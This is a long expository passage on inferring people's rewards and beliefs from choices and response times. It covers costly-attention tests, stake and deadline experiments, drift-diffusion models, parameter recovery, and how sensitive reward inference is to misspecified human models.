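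The evidence from probability matching does not establish that people draw more samples when more money is at stake. Vul and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples, both on a logarithmic scale, but they inferred the number of samples from choice rates. Participants who drew no samples and followed a logistic rule with fixed noise could have produced the same correlation.

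The correlation also fits poorly with their account of the best budget, in which the only drawback of drawing more samples is the time they take. If a study pays the same on every trial, the size of the payment doesn't change the best budget, so participants in a well-paid study have no reason to draw more samples. They would have a reason if samples took effort, or if finishing early let them do something else of fixed value.

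*Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2020) analyses games in which players can sample how their opponents behave, with each sample reducing their net payoff. Raising the payoff of one action makes players choose it more often and faster, and choose the others less often and more slowly. Scaling up all payoffs makes players sample for longer. The paper cites an experiment in which scaling up the incentives lengthened decision times and led to more sophisticated play.

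### A test for costly attention

Some economists believe that people weigh the benefit of thinking against its cost, but nobody can observe the cost directly. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of this idea that doesn't require knowing the cost. The test applies whether people sample step by step or search or pay attention in other ways. The experimenter needs tasks with right answers, so that she can record how often people give each answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

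In one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and each participant answered 50 questions at each level of reward. There was no time limit, and anyone could have found the right answer by counting, but very few people did.

Participants who finished early had to wait in the laboratory until everyone was done, so saving time earned them nothing. If people stopped sampling only to avoid losing earning time, these participants would have had no reason to stop before they were sure. Their mistakes suggest that people also stop to avoid effort or boredom.

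One of the two conditions in Caplin and Dean's test is that people use what they have learned sensibly, so that on the trials where they gave a particular answer, switching to another would not have paid more on average. In the ball task, this means people say "49" more often when 49 balls are red than when 51 are.

The other condition, from Caplin and Dean, is that people could not raise their total reward by swapping the attention they give to different problems, however many problems are involved. In the ball task, this means that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. In the pooled results of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025), people were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 75% of the time for 95 points, so one question of each kind earned them an average of 5 × 0.67 + 95 × 0.75, or 74.6 points. If they had swapped the attention they gave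 to the two questions, they would have earned only 67.4.

Some cost of attention can explain the choices if and only if both conditions hold. The pooled data satisfy both, and Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either in 81% of participants.

The choices also put bounds on the cost of attention. Raising accuracy from 67% to 71% would have been worth 0.04 × 5, or 0.2 points, on the 5-point questions, where people didn't make that improvement. It was worth 0.04 × 40, or 1.6 points, on the 40-point questions, where they did. The extra attention must therefore cost between 0.2 and 1.6 points. Repeating this calculation for the higher rewards and adding the results gives a cost of between 2.7 and 5.2 points for going from 67% to 75%. Dean and Neligh paid for one question chosen at random out of 200, so this is roughly half a cent to one cent per question.

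Asking more questions at the same four rewards would not narrow this range. An observer could narrow it by adding rewards between those four or by assuming more about the form of the cost. *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) shows how to estimate the cost from choices if it equals the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty.

### How strongly accuracy responds

Passing the test is weak evidence for sampling, because someone who follows a logistic rule with fixed noise also becomes more accurate as the reward rises. The size of the increase in accuracy is more informative.

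Applied economists often assume that attention costs are proportional to the information a person gains, measured by Shannon entropy. In the ball task, this assumption implies the logistic rule, so the log-odds of a right answer should be proportional to the number of points. The table compares the pooled results with two versions of this prediction, one fitted to the smallest reward and one to the largest.

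| Points for a right answer | Observed accuracy | Logistic rule fitted at 5 points | Logistic rule fitted at 95 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 61% |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Neither version's prediction is close. The reward rose 19-fold, but the log-odds rose by only 55%. An observer who assumed fixed noise would think 95 points were worth about one and a half times as much to these people as 5 points. Pooling data from different people can flatten a curve like this, but Dean and Neligh found that individuals also typically responded less than the entropy assumption predicts. They again reject costs that are linear in entropy in the published version (Dean and Neligh, 2023).

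Under the threshold rule, the same figures imply that people required a 55% larger lead when 95 points were at stake than when 5 were, which would take about 2.3 times as many samples. This treats all the data as one person's and assumes that each sample was equally reliable at every reward. Response times would be a good check on this estimate.

The results don't suggest that people imagined whether their points would pay off, at least with one sample. If they had done so with one sample, they would have guessed on 95% of the 5-point questions and been right at most 52.5% of the time.

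In another experiment, Dean and Neligh raised the value of thinking by adding an option. At first there were two options. One paid 50 points whatever the number of red balls. In one version, the other paid 40 points if 49 balls were red and 55 if 51 were. Counting the balls could add only 2.5 points on average, so most people had little reason to do it. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise, which raised the average gain from knowing the number of red balls to 27.5 points.

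A person who counts 51 red balls should take the second option, so adding the third can make the second more popular. This can't happen if people gather information in a fixed way, or if their tastes just vary from trial to trial, because a new option can then only take choices away from the old ones. Dean and Neligh strongly reject that restriction, and the changes they saw broadly fit people who pay more attention when it is worth more. A fixed sample budget can't explain this result either.

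Caplin and colleagues test more directly whether people have a fixed capacity that they use as well as they can. If so, people could have given the 5-point questions the attention they gave the 95-point ones at no extra cost, and would have earned 3.75 points per question instead of 3.35. Missed gains like this count against the idea. Caplin and colleagues find significant missed gains in ball counting and in a task where people judge which shape appears most often.

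Caplin and colleagues also reanalysed data from Dewan and Neligh (2020), who had people estimate the number of dots on a screen and the size of an angle, with prizes of $10 or $20. Dot counting again responded to incentives at both prize sizes, but there was no strong evidence that angle judgments did. People may reach the limit of their eyesight with little effort, or a better judgment may take more effort than the prize is worth. An observer who raises the stakes and sees no change therefore can't tell whether the budget is fixed or more thought wouldn't have helped.

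### Very high stakes

The rewards in the ball task were small, and people might behave differently when more money is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They randomly assigned the students to a bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130) for a right answer. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

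The students worked on problems that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. Other problems tested whether people ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a medical test, whether they can tell which cards would show that a rule is false, and whether an irrelevant number sways their estimates.

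The hundredfold increase in the bonus raised response times by 39% on average. Accuracy on bat-and-ball type questions rose from 38% to about 48%. It did not improve significantly in the other tasks, and even with the large bonus, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong. The professional economists and students who gave Enke and colleagues forecasts had expected accuracy to improve by about a quarter.

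This fits the general pattern that time responds more than accuracy, but time rose less than the simple sampling model predicts. With a fixed cost per sample, raising the stakes a hundredfold should multiply the number of samples many times over. Time spent reading may account for some of the gap, since students averaged between 99 and 425 seconds per question without a bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that thinking may be very costly, or that students may have been overconfident or believed more effort wouldn't help.

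The students may have been right about that. If someone always starts the bat-and-ball problem with the same mistaken subtraction, they can draw fifty samples and get 10 shillings each time. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving such problems often depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. They also argue that their anchoring results rule out a model by Lieder and colleagues, in which people stop adjusting away from an irrelevant number because more adjustment isn't worth the time. That model predicts less bias at higher stakes, but the irrelevant number moved estimates about as much with the large bonus as with the small one.

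An observer can't assume that a person wants whatever she keeps choosing when the stakes are high, because she might be drawing more samples from the same distorted view of her options.

### Charging for time

An experimenter can also keep the payoffs fixed and make thinking more expensive. Because the options stay the same, this avoids the difficulty about how reward grows with money. In *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij had people choose between lotteries, reduced their earnings for every second they took, and varied the size of that reduction.

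When time cost more, people chose faster and made more mistakes. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij counted a choice as a mistake if it was inconsistent with the person's own estimated preferences. In a drift-diffusion model, the boundaries were lower, as we would expect if people settled for less evidence. Estimated risk aversion did not change significantly. An observer hopes for this result, because a change in the budget should not change the estimated rewards.

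The experiment also shows that comparing slow choices with fast ones can mislead an observer about the value of thinking. In the raw data, slower choices were worse, because people took longer over harder problems. When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij used only the differences in time caused by their random assignment of costs, they found that more time strongly reduced mistakes.

It is less clear whether people spend their time well. Suppose the neighbour averages samples of the minutes he would save by taking the bridge, and the samples have a standard deviation of ten minutes. The table shows his gain from drawing four samples instead of one, according to the averaging formula.

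| Bridge's true advantage | Right with one sample | Right with four samples | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 54% | 58% | 0.04 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 84% | 98% | 1.4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.04 minutes |

He should think longest when the advantage is moderate, yet people tend to take longest when the options are nearly equal. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij reply that long deliberation over a close choice can be rational because, although less is at stake, extra time may improve the choice more. Their argument explains why he should think longer about a 10-minute advantage than a 30-minute one, but it doesn't explain why he would think long about a 1-minute advantage, unless he hasn't yet discovered that the roads are nearly equal.

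Evidence from other settings suggests that many people misjudge how much to think. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the harm of having less time for later ones. Skilled players balanced the two, but weaker players spent too long. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged how much effort attention took them.

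An observer who infers a person's budget from the stakes, assuming she chose it optimally, may therefore get the budget wrong. It is safer to vary the stakes and measure how long she takes.

### Deadlines

A deadline limits a person's sample budget without relying on the person to set that budget. If the neighbour needs 0.4 seconds to read the options and 0.25 seconds per sample, he has time for two samples with a one-second deadline and six with a two-second deadline. Doubling the deadline triples his budget, so an observer who ignores reading time will misjudge how much thinking each deadline allows.

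Deadlines can also help measure reading time. Suppose the neighbour has to answer exactly when a signal comes, and he uses all the time he has. He takes the bridge 69% of the time when the signal comes after 1 second and 84% when it comes after 2.8 seconds. These rates correspond to z-scores of 0.5 and 1.0. If evidence builds up at a steady drift, the z-score grows with the square root of decision time, so he must have had four times as long to decide in the second case. Only a reading time of 0.4 seconds makes this true, because it leaves 0.6 and 2.4 seconds. His drift is then 0.5/√0.6, or about 0.65.

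When some outcomes are rare, the effect of a deadline can look like a change in taste for risk. If a deadline cuts the woman's budget from five samples to one, her rate of taking the 10% chance of £100 falls from 41% to 10%, and she seems to have become more averse to risk. But if she is choosing between a 90% chance of £100 and a sure £85, the same deadline makes her look fond of risk. With five samples, she takes this gamble only if she imagines winning every time, which happens on 59% of trials, while with one sample she takes it on 90% of trials.

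An experimenter who used only one kind of gamble could easily mistake a smaller sample budget for a different reward. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij summarise earlier deadline experiments as finding either no effect or slightly more risk aversion. Few-sample choice could produce either result, depending on the gambles used, so testing this explanation requires both gambles that usually pay and gambles that rarely do.

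People may also respond to a deadline by changing how they choose. Under the threshold rule, the neighbour could keep his usual margin and take whichever road is ahead when time runs out, or he could settle for a smaller margin from the start. A person in a hurry might stop imagining outcomes and take the option with the larger prize. Howard finds that chess players depart further from the best use of their time when they have less of it. Busemeyer found that longer deadlines sometimes made people less accurate, which a larger budget alone can't explain. Both findings make it risky to assume that hurried people deliberate in the same way as others but with fewer samples.

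## Fitting the joint model and checking what it recovered

Before the observer recruits anyone, he can check whether his planned experiment would reveal a person's rewards. He chooses the rewards, beliefs and sample budget of an imaginary person, simulates her answers, and sees whether his fitting method returns those values. Researchers call this parameter recovery.

### Writing one likelihood for all the data

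He first needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each possible set of unknowns. Suppose the woman chooses between sure sums and gambles, he times every choice, and he sometimes asks how likely she thinks she is to win. If her budget can change from one choice to the next, the likelihood is

L = Π [ Σ w_k · P(c_i | k) · f(t_i | k) ] × Π g(y_j).

The first product runs over her choices, the sum over possible budgets, and the second product over her stated beliefs. w_k is the share of choices on which she draws k samples, and P(c_i | k) is the probability that k samples lead to the choice she made, which depends on her rewards and beliefs. f(t_i | k) is the probability density of her response time, which depends on how long a sample takes and how long she spends reading. g(y_j) is the probability of a stated belief, for example under the Bayesian Sampler.

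The observer has to multiply the choice and time terms before he sums over budgets, because the same samples produce both. Suppose the chooser is offered a gamble with a 10% chance of a large prize, and she draws one sample on half of her choices and five on the rest. She takes the gamble on 10% of her quick choices and 41% of her slow ones. If he fitted choices and times separately, he would see only the average, about 25%, and miss the difference between quick and slow choices that reveals the two budgets.

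Her stated beliefs help because the same belief appears in both g and P. He should still let the number of samples behind a stated belief differ from the number behind a choice. If he thinks she follows the threshold rule, he can replace everything in the square brackets with the drift-diffusion model's probability density for that choice at that time.

Next he fixes the units. He can set the reward for winning nothing at 0 and for a sure £10 at 1. In a drift-diffusion model he also has to fix the noise, and conventions differ. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* gives 0.1 as the conventional standard deviation, whereas the calculations above used 1. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* measures caution by the distance between the two boundaries, which is twice the distance from the starting point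 to either one. Under these two conventions, the neighbour's drift of 0.64 and boundary of 1.07 would become 0.064 and 0.21, which describe the same behaviour.

### A simulation small enough to run

Suppose the observer invents a woman who draws five samples per choice, values every pound equally, and believes she has a 10% chance of winning whenever she has to judge the odds herself. In the first block, she chooses between £10 for certain and a 50% chance of a prize of £11, £14, £20, £30 or £80. He tells her the odds and offers each prize 20 times. In the second block, she chooses 100 times between £10 for certain and a gamble that pays £200 if she wins, and she has to judge the odds.

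He then pretends not to know her budget, her belief or the power to which she raises money to get reward. For each possible budget, he finds the power and belief that make the data most probable, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its value at the true budget. Statisticians call the resulting curve a profile likelihood. The table shows the approximate expected drops, calculated from the sampling rule.

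| Samples per choice | Drop in log-likelihood, first block | Reward powers that fit best | Belief needed to match the second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | any | 41% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 0.63 to 2.06 | 23% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.00 to 1.21 | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 to 1.32 | 10% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.14 | 7% |
| 9 | 2.4 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 6% |
| 11 | 2.0 | 1.00 to 1.14 | 5% |

The second block alone would give a flat curve, because every budget has some belief that predicts her choice rate exactly. The first block rules out one sample and usually two, but it barely separates the larger budgets. A drop of 3 means the data are about 20 times as probable under the true budget. For budgets of three or more samples, most of the drops are about the same size as chance differences between data sets.

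The observer can recover her rewards much better than her budget. For budgets of three to eleven samples, the best-fitting powers all lie between 0.83 and 1.32, so he could conclude that she values money roughly in proportion to its amount. He would learn little about her belief, which might be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

He should therefore improve the design before collecting any data. If he doubled the number of choices at the same five prizes, the drop for seven samples would rise to only 2.0. If he instead spread the 200 choices over ten prizes (£11, £12, £13, £16, £18, £24, £26, £45, £55 and £100), it would rise to 5.0. Her choice rate changes at slightly different prizes under budgets of five and seven samples, and the extra prizes reveal the difference.

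Stated beliefs would help too. If he could establish that she believes her chance is 10%, give or take three percentage points, only budgets of four to seven would match the second block. Response times would add little unless he knew how long a sample takes.

He simulates several hundred women with different budgets, powers and beliefs, fits each one, and plots the recovered values against the true ones. If the design works, the points lie close to the diagonal for all three unknowns. If the recovered budget is the same whatever the true one was, the data contain almost no information about it. If he tends to underestimate the beliefs of the same women whose budgets he overestimates, the data still don't adequately separate budget from belief.

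He should plot the rewards as well as the budgets, a comparison that Jacob and colleagues did not report for their mazes. Simulating some women who follow the threshold rule and fitting their choices with the fixed-budget rule would also show how badly the wrong rule distorts his estimates. He should begin the real experiment only when the profile likelihood falls clearly on both sides of the true budget.

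### Identifiable is not the same as estimable

A quantity is estimable if a realistic amount of data determines it closely enough to be useful. Proofs of identifiability assume unlimited data, so they don't show that a quantity is estimable. Helzner measured the gap between identifiability and estimability in a model with three outcomes, a logistic choice rule, and no sample budget.

Helzner compared two designs over 100 sets of simulated data. The first had 50 choices between options whose odds the simulated person had to judge. The second replaced 25 of these with choices between gambles with stated odds, which make the rewards identifiable. The second design narrowed the range of plausible rewards by 0.8%, with a 90% interval from 0.6% to 1.2%. The typical error in the rewards was practically unchanged, with an estimated improvement of 0.3% and an interval from −4.0% to 4.5%.

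Stated odds did not help estimate the person's sensitivity to reward either. The error was 8.1% larger with the mixed design, though the interval ran from 22.0% larger to 6.8% smaller. Doubling the judged choices from 25 to 50 reduced this error by 27.1%, with an interval from 15.0% to 38.5%. That is close to the 29% we would expect if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices.

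These results show that an observer can satisfy the conditions of an identifiability proof and still learn almost nothing extra from 25 choices. They don't show that gambles with stated odds are useless, because Helzner had not chosen the gambles to be informative about rewards. Helzner suggests offering a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, which would test the middle reward directly.

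Simulation-based calibration, a common check on fitting software, would not have revealed the problem. The analyst draws true values from the prior (the distribution describing what he believed before seeing data), simulates data from them, and fits the model. He then checks that the 90% intervals contain the true values 90% of the time, and likewise for other intervals. Helzner's fits passed for rewards and beliefs, although the data had barely informed either. An analyst who ignored the data and always reported his prior would also pass. Calibration can catch programming errors, but only the recovery plot shows how much the analyst has learned from the data.

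Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that reward functions fitted to larger and larger sets of a person's choices may never approach the true one, even when complete knowledge of her preferences would determine her rewards uniquely. They prove that, for many standard theories, this problem disappears if the options pay money and she always prefers an option that pays more in every circumstance. A growing series of experiments that pins down her preferences then pins down her beliefs and rewards too.

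Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes, as long as the person chooses the better option more often than the worse one. The woman who draws one sample breaks this condition when she chooses £5 over a gamble worth £10 to her on 90% of trials, so their guarantee wouldn't apply if an observer treated her samples as ordinary noise.

### Comparing predicted and observed times

If the observer uses a drift-diffusion model, he should also test whether it describes the person. He can't do this with the choice rate and average decision time alone, because some constant boundary and drift will always match those two numbers. *Testing the Drift Diffusion Model* develops a test that uses the whole distribution of decision times.

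Let p(t) be the share of choices made at time t that go to the more popular option. The observer calculates how unbalanced the choices are at each time,

I(t) = (2p(t) − 1) · ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))),

and averages this over all choices. The drift must then be

v = √(average I / (2 · average time)),

and the log-odds rule for a shrinking boundary then gives its height at time t:

b(t) = ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) / (2v).

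If any drift-diffusion model of this kind produced the data, these are its drift and boundary, even if the boundary changes over time. For the neighbour who takes the bridge on 80% of trips at every speed, after one second on average, they give 0.64 and 1.07, as before. (The estimation formulas in a 2019 draft of the paper leave out both factors of two, which would put the drift at 0.91.)

The observer then simulates many decisions with this drift and boundary and counts how many finish in each time interval. If the counts differ from the real ones by more than chance and estimation error could explain, he rejects the model.

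This test could have prevented the earlier mistake about the woman who draws one sample and takes the £5 on 90% of trials. If the drift-diffusion model explains her choices by a strong preference, it also predicts that her decision times have a standard deviation of about 0.76 seconds. If nearly all of them are close to one second, the observer can reject the model and its conclusion about her rewards. The test would miss the mistake if her time per sample happened to vary by the predicted amount.

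Having three options also allows a test of the rewards. If drift measures a difference in reward, the drift for A over B plus the drift for B over C must equal the drift for A over C. The neighbour's drifts were 0.39 for the bridge over the tunnel and 0.31 for the bridge over the ferry, so his drift for the ferry over the tunnel should be 0.08. The full model also requires the same boundary for every pair, and the neighbour violates this because he demands more evidence when the ferry is an option.

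The test applies to decision time, so the observer has to remove reading time first. Otherwise he might reject a correct model because no one can answer in the first 0.4 seconds.

### Could these models fit anything?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, argue that the testable predictions of widely used response-time models come from technical assumptions. Most applications let the drift vary from trial to trial, usually following a normal distribution. Jones and Dzhafarov prove that if this distribution can have any shape, the models can exactly match every possible pattern of choices and response times.

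The reason is easiest to see when the noise within each decision is negligible. Evidence then grows in a straight line, so with a boundary of 1, a drift of 0.5 produces a choice after two seconds. The observer can therefore reproduce any set of recorded choices, and the time each one took, by picking a suitable drift for each trial. For example, he could fit the one-sample woman perfectly by giving her a drift of 1 towards the £5 on 90% of trials and towards the gamble on the rest.

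Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) object in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model* that noise within each decision is central to the model researchers use, and that the straight-line construction removes it. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) argues that a model with unlimited freedom would obviously fit anything, and that this is why nobody had proposed one in over 50 years. It also rejects the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their assumptions about distributions. Jones and Dzhafarov answered both replies in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models* (2014).

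The replies are right that a model with stated restrictions can fail. The version with one fixed drift per pair would wrongly predict the one-sample woman's times. But if an observer responds by letting her drift vary, and then her starting point and reading time, the resulting model may fit because he has made it flexible enough.

Jones (2021) revisited the dispute in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, keeping the noise in the model and requiring the distribution of drifts to have a single peak and to stay the same whether people are told to be fast or careful. In simulations based on real data, varying drifts could still closely imitate the effects of varying starting points. This matters for recovering rewards because varying drifts suggest changing preferences, while varying starting points may reflect only a habit of leaning one way before thinking.

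Adding parameters may not be worth it. For the standard laboratory task of judging which way dots are moving, *Measuring the completeness of race models for perceptual decision making* (2023) finds that the simple drift-diffusion model already describes the data almost completely and that more complex models overfit. This may not hold for choices between snacks or gambles, but it is a good reason to start with few parameters. If the observer does add some, he should refit with several distribution shapes and check whether the order of the rewards changes.

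An observer can also check the model with real people. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analysed the same 14 data sets without knowing how the organisers had manipulated participants' behaviour in each. An observer could run a small version of this test by asking a colleague to change either the prizes or the instructions about speed, then trying to tell from the fitted values which had changed.

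### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so the observer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure a model's error by how much its predicted choice probabilities differ from the person's true ones.

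When actions vary continuously, as a driver's speed does, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the observer's model is nearly correct. Suppose an observer infers how much a driver values punctuality from a few recorded speeds. We can invent a second driver who values it very differently but is unusually likely to choose exactly those speeds. At all other speeds she behaves as the observer's model predicts, so the model is nearly correct for her. Yet the squared error in her inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

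Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since we had to build her peculiarity around the data. They then prove that if choices respond to reward in a regular enough way,

average squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) · model error.

Here c measures how sharply the probability of the choices curves as the reward changes. Halving the model error halves this limit, so more accurate models of people tend to give more accurate reward estimates.

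Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the data identify the reward, with c greater than zero, so it doesn't cover the main problem with few-sample deliberators. When the observer can change the budget and reward together without changing the predicted choices, the likelihood is flat in that direction and c is zero. The likelihood is also flat in the one-sample woman's reward for the prize, because a larger prize doesn't change what she does.

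A model can also fit a person's choices perfectly and still have a large error as the theorem measures it. The theorem's error is found by giving the model her true rewards, which the observer doesn't know, and comparing its predictions with her choices. A logistic rule fitted the choices of the woman who draws one sample perfectly by valuing £5 at half as much as £100. Given the true value of a twentieth, the same rule predicts that she will take a 10% chance of £100 over £5 on 57% of trials, but she takes it on only 10%.

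The experiments support the encouraging result under milder conditions. Simulated players crossed grids while either underestimating the chance of slipping or undervaluing later rewards, and others steered a spacecraft with a mistaken idea of its engine power. In each case, small errors in the model came with small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated its behaviour as the truth. As they blended more of the program into their model of a near-perfect pilot, they inferred the landing site more accurately. This was an easy test because only one number was unknown and every blend moved the model directly towards the right answer.

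Assuming that errors are random can still lead to wrong conclusions about what people value. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed the logistic rule. Wrongly assuming the logistic rule harmed the observer's inferences more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see the better one farther away. The observer who assumes the logistic rule concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

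Hong and colleagues also found that the error grew gradually when they simulated partly trained pilots. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that this can't be guaranteed for some kinds of learner.

### Reporting every reward that fits

If the experiment doesn't resolve the trade-off, the observer shouldn't report only the best-fitting rewards, because fitting software returns an answer even when the model is wrong. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a fitted model as a projection of behaviour onto parameters chosen by the analyst, so the result depends on both the behaviour and that choice.

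He can instead report every combination of budget, belief and reward whose likelihood is close to the best, and his rule for what counts as close. In the simulated experiment, suppose he keeps the budgets of three, five, seven, nine and eleven in the table. In all five fits, the woman values money roughly in proportion to its amount, but whether she should take the £200 gamble she has to judge for herself depends on the fit. The gamble is worth about £32 to her with three samples, a belief of 16% and linear rewards, but less than the sure £10 with nine samples, a belief of 6% and a power of 0.85.

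If the prize were £500, the gamble would be the better choice under every combination. An adviser could then recommend it without knowing her budget, assuming that her own belief about the odds is the right one to use. For the £200 prize, the data aren't enough to decide whether to recommend the gamble.

To decide between these combinations, he needs to hold back a condition in which their predictions differ, and write down each prediction before looking at the results. Holding back a random tenth of the choices wouldn't help, because the combinations predict nearly the same behaviour in the original experiment.

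A short deadline would be one such condition. He could shorten it until she takes the gambles with stated even odds half the time whatever the prize, as someone with time for only one sample would. Under the same deadline, her rate of taking the £200 gamble should equal her belief. That would be 16% if she normally draws three samples, 10% if she draws five, and 6% if she draws nine. If she were guessing instead of sampling, she would take this gamble half the time too, and he would know not to use the result.

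Changing the stakes would test the sampling model itself. All the combinations predict that she would choose as before if he multiplied every payoff by ten, provided her sample budget didn't change. With the £14 prize raised to £140, she would still gamble 19% of the time. A logistic rule with fixed noise and linear rewards, fitted to that same rate, predicts that she would almost never gamble. He should time these choices too, in case the higher stakes lead her to draw more samples.
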